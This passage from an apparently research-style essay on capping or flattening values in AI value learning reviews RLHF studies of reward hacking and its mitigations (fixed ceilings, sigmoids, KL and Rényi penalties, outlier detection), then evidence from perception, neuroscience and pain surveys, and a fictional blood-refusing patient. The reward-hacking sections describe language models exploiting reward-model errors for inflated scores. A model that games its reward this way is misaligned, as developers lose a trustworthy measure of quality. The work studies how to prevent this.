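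The moving clip did no better than leaving the scores alone, but Fu and colleagues greatly reduced reward hacking with a fixed ceiling, which replaced every score above 5 with 5. They don't explain why the moving clip failed, but the reason may be that its limits follow the running mean. Suppose the running mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the clip limits rewards to between 1 and 3. If the language model finds a trick that scores 8, the reward is only 3, but that is still the highest reward available, so training makes the trick more common. The running mean then rises towards 8, and the limits rise towards 7 and 9. At those limits, a sensible response that scores 2 gets a reward of 7, while a more extreme version of the trick gets 9. Under the fixed ceiling, both versions of the trick would get 5, so making it more extreme would bring no benefit.

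Keeping rewards within a narrow band did not help much either. Fu and colleagues' version of PPO calculates how much better each output did than expected and normalises these differences within each batch. Small differences in reward can therefore affect training as much as large ones, unless something else in the reward outweighs them.

The contrast between standardising and min-max rescaling needs a different explanation, because at any given moment both are positive affine transformations, which keep the order of the responses. One possible explanation is that training also subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from the starting model. This penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the trained model's responses, the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become. The penalty isn't rescaled with the scores,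 so shrinking the scores makes it relatively stronger. If the scores so far have ranged from −5 to 15, min-max rescaling divides them by 20, which has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by 20. Standardising usually divides by a much smaller number. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the penalty also improved the win rate. If this explanation is right, min-max rescaling works by strengthening the penalty, and its success is not evidence that rescaling is good in itself.

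When Fu and colleagues continued training for a second pass through the data, the win rate under min-max rescaling fell, while the centred sigmoid's stayed high. They also found that the reward model's preferences matched DeepSeek-V3's judgements well until the reward model's estimate of the chance that the new response was better reached about 80 per cent, a score gap of about 1.4 points. Above that, higher scores no longer reliably meant better responses, so flattening them discarded little useful information.

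The gap between 0.10 and 70.81 per cent exaggerates the benefit, because it compares the models after a fixed amount of training. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to improve the best version a developer could save during training. It mainly gives the developer more time to stop before the responses deteriorate.

The results also depend on the model and the training algorithm. With Gemma2-9B, PPO collapsed to a win rate of zero without the sigmoid but remained stable with it. With Qwen3-4B-Base and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the final win rate was slightly higher without the sigmoid, at 84 per cent against 81. With Llama3.1-8B and GRPO, the win rate fell to 52 per cent without the sigmoid and 62 per cent with it.

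### When errors have heavy tails

A stronger KL penalty helped Fu and colleagues, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Kwa and colleagues treat a response's score as its true value plus an error. If errors give the starting model's scores a heavy tail, then for any target average and any limit on KL divergence, some trained model reaches the target within the limit. To see how, suppose that a model gives responses scoring above $t$ with probability $c/t$, and otherwise behaves like the starting model. Its average score is higher by about $c$. If the starting model exceeded $t$ with probability $q(t)$, the KL divergence is about

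$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{q(t)}$$

With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to $t$, which cancels the decrease in the fraction in front of it. The logarithm grows more slowly with a heavier tail, so the divergence shrinks towards zero. The table shows the divergence needed to raise the average by 10.

| | $t = 10{,}000$ | $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses above $t$ after training | 0.1% | 0.001% |
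| KL divergence if $q(t)=e^{-t}$ | 10 | 10 |
| KL divergence if $q(t)=e^{-\sqrt t}$ | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 if $q(t)=e^{-\sqrt t}$ | 86 | 977 |

The higher average score can come entirely from errors, in which case the responses are no better than before. The same can happen if a developer picks responses with very high scores. Suppose true value and error are independent. If both are normally distributed with equal spread, a response that scores 4 above average has an expected true value 2 above average. But if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the expected true value of the selected responses falls back to the average as the required score rises, because an extreme score is then almost certainly the result of an extreme error.

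Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the failure. But the bound has to apply to each response. If a developer applies a sigmoid to the average score instead, training still favors rare, enormous errors. Capping the average over hypotheses failed to protect Ana for a similar reason.

Tests on real reward models were more reassuring. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from a Llama model, and the scores looked approximately normal. They also searched directly for high-scoring text sequences. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

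Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which depends on a power of the probability ratios rather than their logarithm. In the last row of the table, the penalty rises as the responses become more extreme. They prove that limiting this divergence also limits the gain in average score when the tails fall at least as fast as $e^{-x^{\theta}}$ for some positive $\theta$. Power-law tails fall more slowly, so the guarantee does not cover them.

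To test the method, the researchers had to create heavy tails artificially, because open reward models usually have light ones. They raised the size of each score to a power of up to 10 while keeping its sign. At a power of 8, scores of 2 and 3 become 256 and 6,561, but every response keeps its place in the ranking. Under the KL penalty, the relationship between training scores and a stronger reward model's scores became unstable. Higher-order Rényi penalties made the relationship smoother.

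A light-tailed picture also fits the results of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of true quality and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence, the gain in true quality grew roughly as

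$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\,K)}$$

The gain would grow this way if training amounted to picking the best of many normally distributed values using noisy comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. It also implies that a developer should let divergence grow only logarithmically with the amount of data.

Heavy tails therefore look more like a possible future problem than a common present one, and reward hacking can be severe without them. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for KL penalties when noise is light-tailed and leaves heavy-tailed errors to future work. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a last-resort hedge because it limits how far training can go but doesn't correct the reward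 model. Some recent large-scale training runs omit the penalty.

### Excluding unusual responses

A developer can also look for responses that are unusual in themselves, whatever their scores. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, do this with a reward model called InfoRM. It compresses each response into a list of numbers, and its training rewards it for keeping information that predicts people's preferences and penalises it for keeping anything else. The starting model's responses form a cloud in this compressed space, with mean $m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes the cloud's shape. Miao and colleagues measure how far a new response $z$ lies from the cloud by its Mahalanobis distance:

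$$D(z)=\sqrt{(z-m)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-m)}$$

This distance accounts for how much the starting model's responses vary in each direction. If their standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 10 in another, a response 5 units from the centre has a distance of 5 in the first direction but only 0.5 in the second. If the responses are roughly normally distributed, the distance determines the probability that an ordinary response would lie at least that far out. Miao and colleagues flag a response as reward hacking if this probability is below 1 per cent, which in two dimensions means a distance above about 3.

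During training, they also reduce the reward by a multiple of the distance. They used GPT-4 to judge the responses. For Llama2-7B on prompts about helpfulness, InfoRM with the distance penalty beat a standard reward model with a KL penalty in 66.3 per cent of comparisons and lost in 9.6 per cent. Most of that advantage came from the compressed reward model, since InfoRM with the distance penalty beat InfoRM without it in only 28.2 per cent of comparisons and lost in 24.2 per cent. The penalty helped more on prompts about harmlessness, where InfoRM with it won 39.2 per cent and lost 16.3 per cent.

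GPT-4 also labeled which responses were reward hacking, using a list of signs such as excessive caution, padding and missing the point. Those responses lay far from the cloud across four language models and fifteen datasets. Distance from the cloud therefore matches GPT-4's labels, which people may not always agree with. This match also depends on the compression, because outliers in a standard reward model's internal representation were not a reliable sign of reward hacking.

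The distance penalty resembles rejecting a value hypothesis, but because it increases gradually, it is closer to a thin-tailed prior than to a hard limit. It penalises a response for being unfamiliar, even if its score is modest, and does not penalise a familiar response for having an enormous score. Ana would be doing the equivalent if she doubted a hypothesis because it describes values unlike those of any known patient, even if little is at stake. Both approaches can exclude something good. For example, a response much better than anything the starting model would write might also lie outside the cloud.

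In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply something closer to a hard limit. Their method gives the lowest possible value to any next word, or part of a word, that would not occur in the reward model's training data. In principle, it leaves the values of familiar responses unchanged. They first checked that the reward model was unreliable on unfamiliar responses. It agreed with a stronger reward model on 75.91 per cent of comparisons involving familiar responses and 58.10 per cent involving unfamiliar ones, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A designer who limits stakes rarely has such evidence that hypotheses beyond the limit are wrong.

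Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement between two reward models is another warning sign of low quality, but only for outliers. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 among the responses from their attacks and −0.05 among ordinary responses, so penalising disagreement in all responses would mostly add noise.

### Labels and raters that disagree

Filtering labels is riskier than filtering responses, because a label that looks wrong may accurately report what somebody prefers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags suspect labels in widely used datasets and treats noise as pervasive. It also reports that complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement. Some of that disagreement may come from carelessness, but people can also disagree sincerely about an ambiguous question.

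One common correction assumes that raters accidentally reverse a fixed share $\epsilon$ of their choices. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version for direct preference optimisation, and suggests that an $\epsilon$ between 0.05 and 0.2 covers most real datasets. If a share $p$ of the labels favours one answer, the corrected share is

$$p'=\frac{p-\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}$$

The correction cannot distinguish accidental choices from sincere dissent. Suppose that 90 per cent of people prefer one answer, the other 10 per cent sincerely prefer its rival, and nobody makes a mistake. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the correction gives $p' = 0.8/0.8 = 1$, which treats the whole minority as error and makes the best-fitting gap between the answers infinite. With an 80–20 split, the corrected share is 87.5 per cent, and the gap rises from 1.4 to 1.9.

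*Preference VLM* (2025), a robotics paper, assumes that the labels that fit worst are wrong and reverses them, which would count a sincere dissenter as a supporter of the majority. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a paper on image generation, treats noisy labels as part of minority preferences. It tries to identify which label agrees better with the general public and to correct the "negative influence" of the minority. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) points out that majority voting and similar methods assume each question has one correct answer that disagreement has obscured.

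A simulation in *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that filtering loses minority views. In it, 150 artificial annotators, 80 per cent of them in a majority group and the rest in a minority, labelled 500 items with two possible answers. The groups held opposite opinions on some items, and each annotator also answered at random at its own rate. Five established methods for combining labels, including majority voting, recovered the majority's opinions accurately however often the groups disagreed, but they recovered the minority's opinions less accurately as disagreement became more common.

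This result is unsurprising for majority voting, because each item had only five labels. If five people are drawn at random from such a population and all answer sincerely, three or more will belong to the minority only about 6 per cent of the time, and about a third of the time none will.

The more sophisticated methods estimate how reliable each annotator is, and can score sincere dissent as poor work. The estimates of one such method, MACE, had a correlation of 0.58 with the annotators' true reliability, while those of Ivey and colleagues' method, NUTMEG, reached 0.81. NUTMEG uses annotators' backgrounds to infer a separate answer for each group, so it can detect consistent disagreement between groups. The minority's answers were still harder to recover than the majority's because there were fewer labels to learn from. NUTMEG also assumes that everyone in a group gives the same answer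 when they try. It would therefore preserve Ana's refusals if its data placed her in a group that refuses blood, but would treat them as noise if she were the only person with that view.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses the opposite filter. To train a reward model for a minority, it keeps only the comparisons on which the minority disagrees with a general reward model. This preserves the minority's distinctive preferences, but it also collects labelling mistakes. Suppose that the minority really disagrees with the general reward model on 20 per cent of comparisons and that raters reverse 10 per cent of all labels by mistake. Then 31 per cent of the labels that the filter keeps are mistakes.

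### Errors of a proxy and strong preferences

In the experiments on abnormal scores, errors in a proxy for human judgement became serious because training searched a huge number of possible responses for those with the highest scores. A value learner can have the same problem if it compares many options. Suppose that it estimates the value to Ana of 1,000 possible treatment plans, and that the true values and the errors are independent and normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will typically be about 4.6, but the true value of that plan will be only about 2.3. Flattening high estimates would weaken the system's incentive to pursue such overestimates, and the results for the fixed ceiling and the centred sigmoid support doing so.

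The million days in the extreme hypothesis about Ana may accurately describe what she would give up, rather than result from a search of this kind. A sigmoid would flatten the figure in either case. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, a separate judge showed that very high scores had stopped tracking quality. The equivalent finding for human values would be independent evidence that people whose choices imply enormous stakes care no more than people whose choices imply moderate ones. None of these experiments looked for such evidence or measured how much a cap would harm someone whose stakes really are enormous.

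## What perception and the brain say about limits on valuation

Psychology and neuroscience might provide independent evidence about how much anyone can care. A brain has finitely many neurons, and each can fire only so fast, so the signals that represent value must have an upper limit. If that limit also applied to people's values, a designer could use biology instead of guesswork to set a cap.

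### From stimulus to sensation

The oldest evidence concerns the senses. In 1834 Ernst Weber reported that the smallest difference people can notice between two stimuli, $\Delta I$, grows in proportion to their intensity $I$:

$$\frac{\Delta I}{I}=k$$

If $k$ is 0.1, a person who can just tell 100 grams from 110 needs a difference of 100 grams to tell a heavier weight from one kilogram. Gustav Fechner went further in 1860 and proposed that the strength of a sensation, $p$, is logarithmic:

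$$p=K\ln\frac{I}{I_0}$$

Here $K$ is a constant and $I_0$ is the intensity at which sensation begins. *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world* (2016) reconstructs Fechner's reasoning. He treated every just noticeable difference as an equal step in sensation and added up the steps. With $k=0.1$, it takes about 24 steps to get from an intensity of 1 to 10, and about 145 to get from 1 to 1,000,000.

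Maes (2020) notes in *Statistical mechanical foundation of Weber-Fechner laws* that Weber's law follows from Fechner's. The converse requires assuming that all just noticeable differences feel equally large, which Fechner did not justify. *Neural scaling laws* also discusses models in which the nervous system adjusts its scale to the magnitudes it usually meets. Those models give a logarithmic scale only if the frequency of a magnitude $I$ is proportional to $1/I$. The curve would then reflect how common different magnitudes are, and we couldn't infer from it how much they matter.

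In the 1950s the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens asked people to put numbers on their sensations directly, and fitted a power law to the answers:

$$\psi=kI^{a}$$

The exponent $a$ depends on the sense. It is about a third for brightness, so doubling the light makes it look only about 26 per cent brighter. It is about 3.5 for electric shock through the fingers, so doubling the current makes the shock feel 11 times as strong.

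Eugene Galanter applied the method to money in the early 1960s, asking people how large a gift would make them twice as happy as a smaller one. The answers roughly fitted a power law with an exponent a little below one half, so doubling the happiness took more than four times the money. Economists later found no significant difference between utilities for money based on direct judgements and those inferred from choices.

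But Stevens's numbers are hard to interpret. If people judge sound B to be twice as loud as sound A, and sound C three times as loud as B, they should judge C six times as loud as A. Ellermeier and Faulhammer tested this in 2000 and found that people do not, so when someone calls a sensation "twice as strong", "twice" may not mean a ratio of two.

Even taken at face value, these laws put no upper limit on sensation. Suppose the strength of Ana's feeling about a loss depends on how many days she loses. Under Fechner's law with $I_0$ at one day, losing a million days would feel six times as bad as losing ten. Under a power law with an exponent of one half, it would feel about 316 times as bad. Both curves compress large losses but never stop rising. Researchers most often assume that utility is a power function, a logarithm or a negative exponential (Kirby 2011, *An Empirical Assessment of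 the Form of Utility Functions*). Of the three, only the negative exponential levels off whatever its parameters, and if it does so only at amounts far larger than small gifts, we can't use data on small gifts to distinguish it from the others.

A designer who cites Fechner to justify taking a logarithm or sigmoid of utility also risks compressing the same thing twice. Laws like Fechner's relate a quantity in the world, such as light or money, to a person's response, and utilities already measure the response. If Ana's choices show that avoiding blood is worth a million units to her, that number already reflects any dulling of her response to large quantities.

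### Value signals that adapt to the range on offer

Recordings from single neurons bear more directly on the question, because they show how a limited signal represents rewards of very different sizes. Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz (2005), in *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons*, recorded from the midbrains of two macaque monkeys. Each of three pictures signalled two equally likely amounts of juice. For one monkey, these were nothing and either 0.05, 0.15 or 0.50 millilitres, depending on the picture.

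When the juice arrived, the 57 neurons recorded in that animal responded almost identically to all three amounts, although the largest was ten times the smallest. The neurons were capable of responding differently to the amounts, since 43 of 55 neurons fired significantly more for the largest than for the smallest when juice came without a picture to announce it. In the other monkey, 0.15 millilitres of juice raised activity when the alternative was 0.05 and lowered it when the alternative was 0.50.

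So the neurons' response when the juice is delivered is roughly $(r-m)/s$, where $r$ is the reward, $m$ is the expected reward and $s$ measures how much the possible rewards vary. Developers apply the same standardising formula to reward models. The neurons' earlier response to the pictures already carried information about size, because it grew with the expected amount of juice. Tobler and colleagues suggest that the brain doesn't need to repeat this information at delivery.

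Diederen, Spencer and colleagues (2016) found something similar in people. In *Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum*, participants predicted rewards while in a brain scanner. Activity in the midbrain and the ventral striatum changed more steeply with the size of the prediction error when the rewards varied less.

Another proposal, which Kenway Louie and Paul Glimcher have developed, is divisive normalisation. *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior* describes it as dividing a neuron's activity by a common factor, usually the summed activity of its neighbours. A simple version for the value $V_i$ of option $i$ is

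$$r_i=r_{max}\,\frac{V_i}{c+\sum_j V_j}$$

where $c$ is a constant. With $c=1$, options worth 10 and 5 produce signals of 63 and 31 per cent of the maximum. Options worth 1,000,000 and 500,000 produce 67 and 33 per cent. From the signals alone, one could hardly tell the trivial choice from the momentous one.

The evidence for this formula is mixed. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* found that the formula described neurons well when monkeys chose freely between lotteries, but poorly when only one of the two options could pay out. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* finds that it does not describe well how people represent value while learning. Not all neurons adapt, either. *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards* identified adaptive coding in only about 15 per cent of neurons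 in one part of rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is active in choices between goods.

If the brain simply compared adapted signals, its preferences would depend on which options were available. Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa, one of the team, had shown that some orbitofrontal neurons fire in proportion to the value of one particular juice, with a slope inversely proportional to the range on offer. Suppose juice A comes in amounts of up to 2 drops and juice B in amounts of up to 5. One drop of A then produces half the maximum signal, as do 2.5 drops of B. If the experimenter raises the maximum of B to 10, it takes 5 drops of B to produce half the maximum signal. A monkey that compared these signals directly would then demand twice as much B for each drop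 of A.

In 220 sessions, Rustichini and colleagues halved or doubled the range of one juice midway and measured how much of juice B a monkey would accept in place of juice A. Uncorrected adaptation to the range would have changed this exchange rate by a factor of about two between the two halves of a session. The average ratio between the halves was 1.006, so the exchange rate barely changed, and some later stage of the decision must correct for the range.

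The monkeys' choices depended on the values as they were before the neurons divided them by their spread, so the neurons' adaptation is a weak precedent for a designer who wants to rescale values in the same way. But the experiment tested only a twofold change in the range, and the brain might fail to correct for a 100,000-fold change.

### A happiness signal that resets itself

An economic model explains why evolution might produce a signal like this. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a measuring instrument that helps a creature rank its possible actions. Suppose that a hunter-gatherer chooses where to look for fruit and collects an amount $y$, which depends partly on the choice and partly on luck. The happiness that results is $V(y)$. In the 2005 draft of the paper, Rayo and Becker impose two limits on it:

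- Happiness has a lower and an upper bound, which they set to 0 and 1.
- If the expected happiness of two actions differs by no more than a small threshold $\varepsilon$, the person can't tell which is better.

Evolution favors the function $V$ that leads to the most fruit. Without the bounds, $V$ could be so steep that the threshold hardly mattered. The bounds allow $V$ to be steep only over a short stretch, so the best function is steep where that helps most. Rayo and Becker prove that this function is a single step, with happiness equal to 1 if the harvest reaches a reference point and 0 if it falls short. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero, the reference point approaches the average harvest from the best action.

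For example, one valley might yield 25 pieces of fruit on average and another 20, each with a standard deviation of 5. If happiness rises linearly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 1,000 pieces, expected happiness differs by 0.005 between the valleys. If happiness instead jumps from 0 to 1 at 22.5 pieces, it differs by 0.38. A person who can't notice differences in happiness smaller than 0.05 would notice only the second difference.

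The step has to move when conditions change. If a good season raises the averages to 225 and 220, a step at 22.5 gives a happiness of 1 in both valleys, so happiness no longer guides the choice between them. In the model, the reference point therefore follows whatever predicts the next harvest, such as the person's own and their neighbours' past harvests. In the simplest case, people are happy exactly when they do better than last time. Expected happiness is then the same in every period, however rich or poor the person has become.

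Rayo and Becker also consider the possibility that extreme happiness is physically taxing. The step then becomes a smooth S-shaped curve, much like the sigmoid that a designer might use to saturate values. But their curve moves with circumstances. A saturating transform with a fixed centre and cap leaves large values almost indistinguishable, a defect that evolution avoids in the model.

A designer can't use Rayo and Becker's model to decide where to put a cap. They assume a bound on the grounds that the brain is finite, and do not derive it from evidence. They also point out that any finite bounds give the same results, so 0 and 1 will do.

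### From a bounded signal to bounded utility

The model suggests an argument for limited stakes. In the model, a person cares about the future only through present emotion. People help a friend or store up fat because doing so makes them happy now. The utility that guides each choice is expected happiness, so, like happiness, it must lie between 0 and 1. If all human choices worked this way, it is hard to see how any outcome could matter a million times more than another.

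It could because the 0 and the 1 stand for different things on different occasions. If the valleys yield 250 and 200 pieces with a standard deviation of 50, and the step is at 225, the difference in expected happiness is again 0.38. Ten times as much fruit is at stake and the signal is the same. To recover the stakes, one has to know the range as well as the signal. If a neuron's firing rate $f$ runs from 0 to $F$ over a range of values from 0 to $R$, the value is

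$$v=\frac{f}{F}\,R$$

The bound on $f$ limits precision but does not limit $R$. Suppose that the maximum rate is 20 spikes a second and that random noise shifts the rate by 1. Over a range of 10 days, the noise amounts to half a day. Over a range of 1,000,000 days, it amounts to 50,000 days. A person who compared avoiding blood with going home a day earlier would then be unable to detect the value of the extra day, but would still care enormously about avoiding the blood.

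The reliability parameter $\alpha$ measures how consistently people respond to a given difference in value. If adaptation were complete, $\alpha$ would be inversely proportional to the range, and Ana would notice a difference of half the range equally often whether the range was 10 days or 10,000. A system that assumed the same $\alpha$ for both decisions would interpret equal consistency as equal stakes, and underestimate the larger stakes by a factor of 1,000. Range adaptation therefore gives some reason to expect low reliability when stakes are high, at least for moderate changes in range, which makes that combination a less contrived explanation of Ana's refusals than it seemed.

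A series of choices can reveal a larger ratio than anyone can judge in a single choice. Suppose that nobody can judge a ratio above 100 in one comparison. Ana might still judge that avoiding blood matters 100 times as much as keeping her sight, that her sight matters 100 times as much as avoiding a broken leg, and that a broken leg is as bad as 100 extra days in hospital. Multiplying these ratios makes avoiding blood as important as avoiding a million extra days in hospital. The errors multiply too, so if each ratio is twice what it should be, the total is eight times too high. Ellermeier and Faulhammer's result is also a warning against multiplying judged ratios at all. These problems justify wide uncertainty about the total, but not a ceiling on it.

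A limit on momentary feeling also doesn't limit how long the feeling can last. Suppose the worst possible state is 100 times as bad, moment for moment, as being in hospital instead of at home. If Ana has 40 years to live, her own experience could at worst be as bad as 100 × 14,610 days in hospital, or about 1.5 million days, which is more than the extreme hypothesis claims.

The number of people affected has no such limit. An official choosing between health programmes may feel hardly more about a million days of illness than about a thousand. But the official can still count the days, and would be wrong to let that feeling decide the budget, because the illness happens to other people, each with feelings of their own.

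Finally, people care about things that they will never feel. Ana is unconscious, and her doctors could give her blood without ever telling her. If she refused blood because she thinks it wrong, her objection is not to her own distress, so a limit on how much distress she can feel does not limit how much she would sacrifice to avoid a transfusion. Rayo and Becker would reply that her refusals still had some emotional cause at the time. That may be true, but a limit on the feelings that caused a judgement need not limit what the judgement is about. For example, a mathematician's finite brain can represent the number $10^{100}$.

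### How far apart pains can be

Some researchers think that even momentary experience varies in intensity much more than everyday scales suggest. In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) propose that the most intense pains and pleasures are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and common enough to matter for policy. They use "heavy-tailed" more loosely than statisticians do, because intensity could vary by a factor of 100 and still have an upper limit.

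Gómez-Emilsson and Percy tested the idea in 2019 with a paid online survey. After removing 13 probable bots or frivolous answers, they had 97 respondents. Each described their most painful and second most painful experiences, rated both from 0 to 10, and then said how many times worse the most painful one had been. The median answer was twice as bad. If the worst pain were only 100 times as bad as the mildest, fewer than seven doublings would separate them, which Gómez-Emilsson and Percy find hard to believe.

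The median ratings for the two experiences were 9.6 and 8.0, a ratio of only 1.2. In this comparison, 86 per cent of respondents described a larger ratio than their own ratings implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people use the scale fairly evenly up to about 8 and then squeeze everything worse into the rest of it. If so, a system that treats such ratings as utilities will understate how much worse the most extreme experiences are, even if its designer sets no limit on values.

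The survey only weakly supports the factor of 100, though. It relies on multiplying judged ratios, which failed for loudness. Respondents also struggled with the numbers. Of the 77 who gave otherwise usable answers about pain, 12 rated their second worst experience as more intense than their worst. Excluding those answers favours the hypothesis, but the analysis also left out five answers about pain that claimed ratios near or above 100.

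Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people whose experiences followed either a normal distribution or a log-normal one, in which the logarithm of intensity is normally distributed. The log-normal version matched the pattern of real answers better. But the simulated people all drew their experiences from the same distribution and reported ratios perfectly. Real respondents differ in how they use numbers, and a few who say "fifty times" for emphasis would produce a long tail even if everyone's pains were alike. The comparison also rescaled each set of ratios to run from 0 to 1, which removes information about their absolute size.

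Other evidence comes from pain scales whose makers intend them to be logarithmic. On the KIP scale for cluster headache, a 10 is meant to be ten times as intense as a 5, so each point multiplies the pain by about 1.6, and going from 1 to 10 multiplies it by about 63. The entomologist Justin Schmidt, who rated insect stings on himself, suggested a factor of ten for each point on his scale, so that ten honey bee stings equal one harvester ant sting, and ten harvester ant stings equal one bullet ant sting. Schmidt's factor per point is about six times the KIP scale's, and both scales rest on the testimony of the people who made or use them.

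Cluster headache would be a good test because it is so severe. *Disability in cluster headache is more than attack frequency* describes excruciating attacks on one side of the head that last 15 minutes to three hours. But it is rare. Kamm, Straube and Ruscheweyh (2025), in *Der Cluster Headache Impact Questionnaire*, report that 41 to 124 people in 100,000 have it in their lifetime. A general survey of 97 people will therefore probably include nobody who has had it and miss some of the worst pain there is.

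Studies that recruit patients can overrepresent chronic cases. *Cluster Headache Impact Questionnaire (CHIQ)* (Kamm, Straube and Ruscheweyh, 2022) tested an eight-item questionnaire on 254 patients from a specialist headache centre or a support group. Of these, 44 per cent had the chronic form, compared with about 15 per cent of all cluster headache patients, according to *Validation of the Italian version of the Cluster Headache Impact Questionnaire (CHIQ)*. The questionnaire gave consistent results, but it measures how far the illness disrupts people's lives, not how many times worse an attack is than a milder pain. The Italian paper's estimate that almost 20 per cent of patients have lost a job because of their headaches shows that the stakes are high, but it doesn't provide that ratio either.

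To defend the idea that such ratios are meaningful, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy imagine raising someone's pain until the person just notices a change, counting that as one step, and repeating this until the person notices no further change. This is Fechner's method, and it gives different numbers from Schmidt's. If the smallest increase people notice is 10 per cent, a pain equal to 100 bee stings is 48 steps above a single sting. Counting steps can't settle whether that pain is 100 times as bad, because the answer depends on whether the unit is a sting or a step.

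### The prior that the evidence supports

Two biological arguments for a narrow range of feeling remain. The first is that neurons need a pause after firing, which limits how much activity the brain can produce. The second is that intense sensations probably use energy, so evolution should make them only as strong as necessary. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy answer that the first argument doesn't show where the limit is. They reply to the second that the brain may need spare capacity for the rare occasions when many causes of pain coincide.

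Momentary experience must therefore have a hard limit, but nobody knows where it is. A designer who spreads probability over its possible positions gets a soft prior, in which very intense experiences become steadily less likely but never impossible. A log-normal distribution is a reasonable choice. If the logarithm of intensity has a standard deviation of 1, as in Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's simulation, the 99th percentile is about 100 times the 1st. With a standard deviation of 2, it is about 11,000 times. In both cases the tail is thin enough for the mean to be finite.

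We can use such a prior to test the reasons behind a hypothesis about stakes. Suppose avoiding a blood transfusion is worth a million days to Ana only because of how the transfusion would make her feel. The shorter her distress, the more intense it would have to be. The table assumes the median intensity equals the difference between a day in hospital and a day at home.

| Duration of the distress | Intensity needed (median = 1) | Probability, standard deviation 1 | Probability, standard deviation 2 |
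|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 144,000,000 | 1 in $10^{78}$ | 1 in $3\times10^{20}$ |
| One year | 2,740 | 1 in $8\times10^{14}$ | 1 in 26,000 |
| Forty years | 68 | 1 in 84,000 | 1 in 58 |

Under either assumption, the prior makes the ten-minute explanation so unlikely that a designer can safely ignore a hypothesis that depends on it. For a year of distress, the answer depends almost entirely on the standard deviation, which the survey is too weak to determine. Forty years of distress remains a serious possibility. Under plain averaging, the extreme hypothesis prevails if its probability is above about 1 in 100,000. With the wider distribution, it would prevail even if only one patient in 1,000 suffered distress for that long.

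A designer who extends the limit from experience to all values must assume that people care only about what they or others feel. No evidence from perception or the brain supports that assumption, and people who refuse treatment on principle are evidence against it. Their sacrifices are more direct evidence about stakes than a neuron's firing rate, as are survey answers about how much of their life people would trade for better health.

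## People whose preferences really are extreme

### Refusing blood at the risk of death

Ana is fictional, but doctors regularly treat patients who refuse blood. Jehovah's Witnesses understand the Bible's command to abstain from blood as forbidding transfusions of whole blood, red cells, white cells, platelets and plasma. They leave smaller components, such as albumin, to each member's conscience. Many carry a signed card refusing transfusions in case they arrive at hospital unconscious.

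Some people who refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds die as a result. In 2002 Jeffrey Carson and colleagues reported on 300 such patients whose haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, fell to 8 grams per decilitre or less after surgery. Nobody whose level stayed above 7 died, but about a third of those whose level fell to between 4.1 and 5 did.

We can calculate the minimum stakes for somebody who refuses blood at that level of risk. Suppose Ana has 40 years to live, and a day in hospital is worth four fifths as much to her as a day at home. One unit, the value of leaving hospital a day earlier, is a fifth of the value of a day at home, so the rest of her life is worth about 73,000 units. If refusing blood adds a one in three chance of death, she gives up about 24,000 units on average, so refusing must matter at least that much to her. A designer who capped stakes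 at 100 units would underestimate hers by a factor of at least 240.

If refusing meant certain death, the minimum would rise to 73,000 units, and Ana would have no more of her own life to give up. So her decisions about her own treatment can't show whether her commitment is absolute or very strong but finite. If it is finite, she would accept blood for a large enough benefit, such as saving a hundred other people.

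People may also answer "never" because they object to the question. Someone who says in a survey that no sum could make up for the loss of a forest may mean that nobody should put a price on forests. We can infer little from that answer about how they would vote on next year's forestry budget.

### Whether protected values hold under questioning

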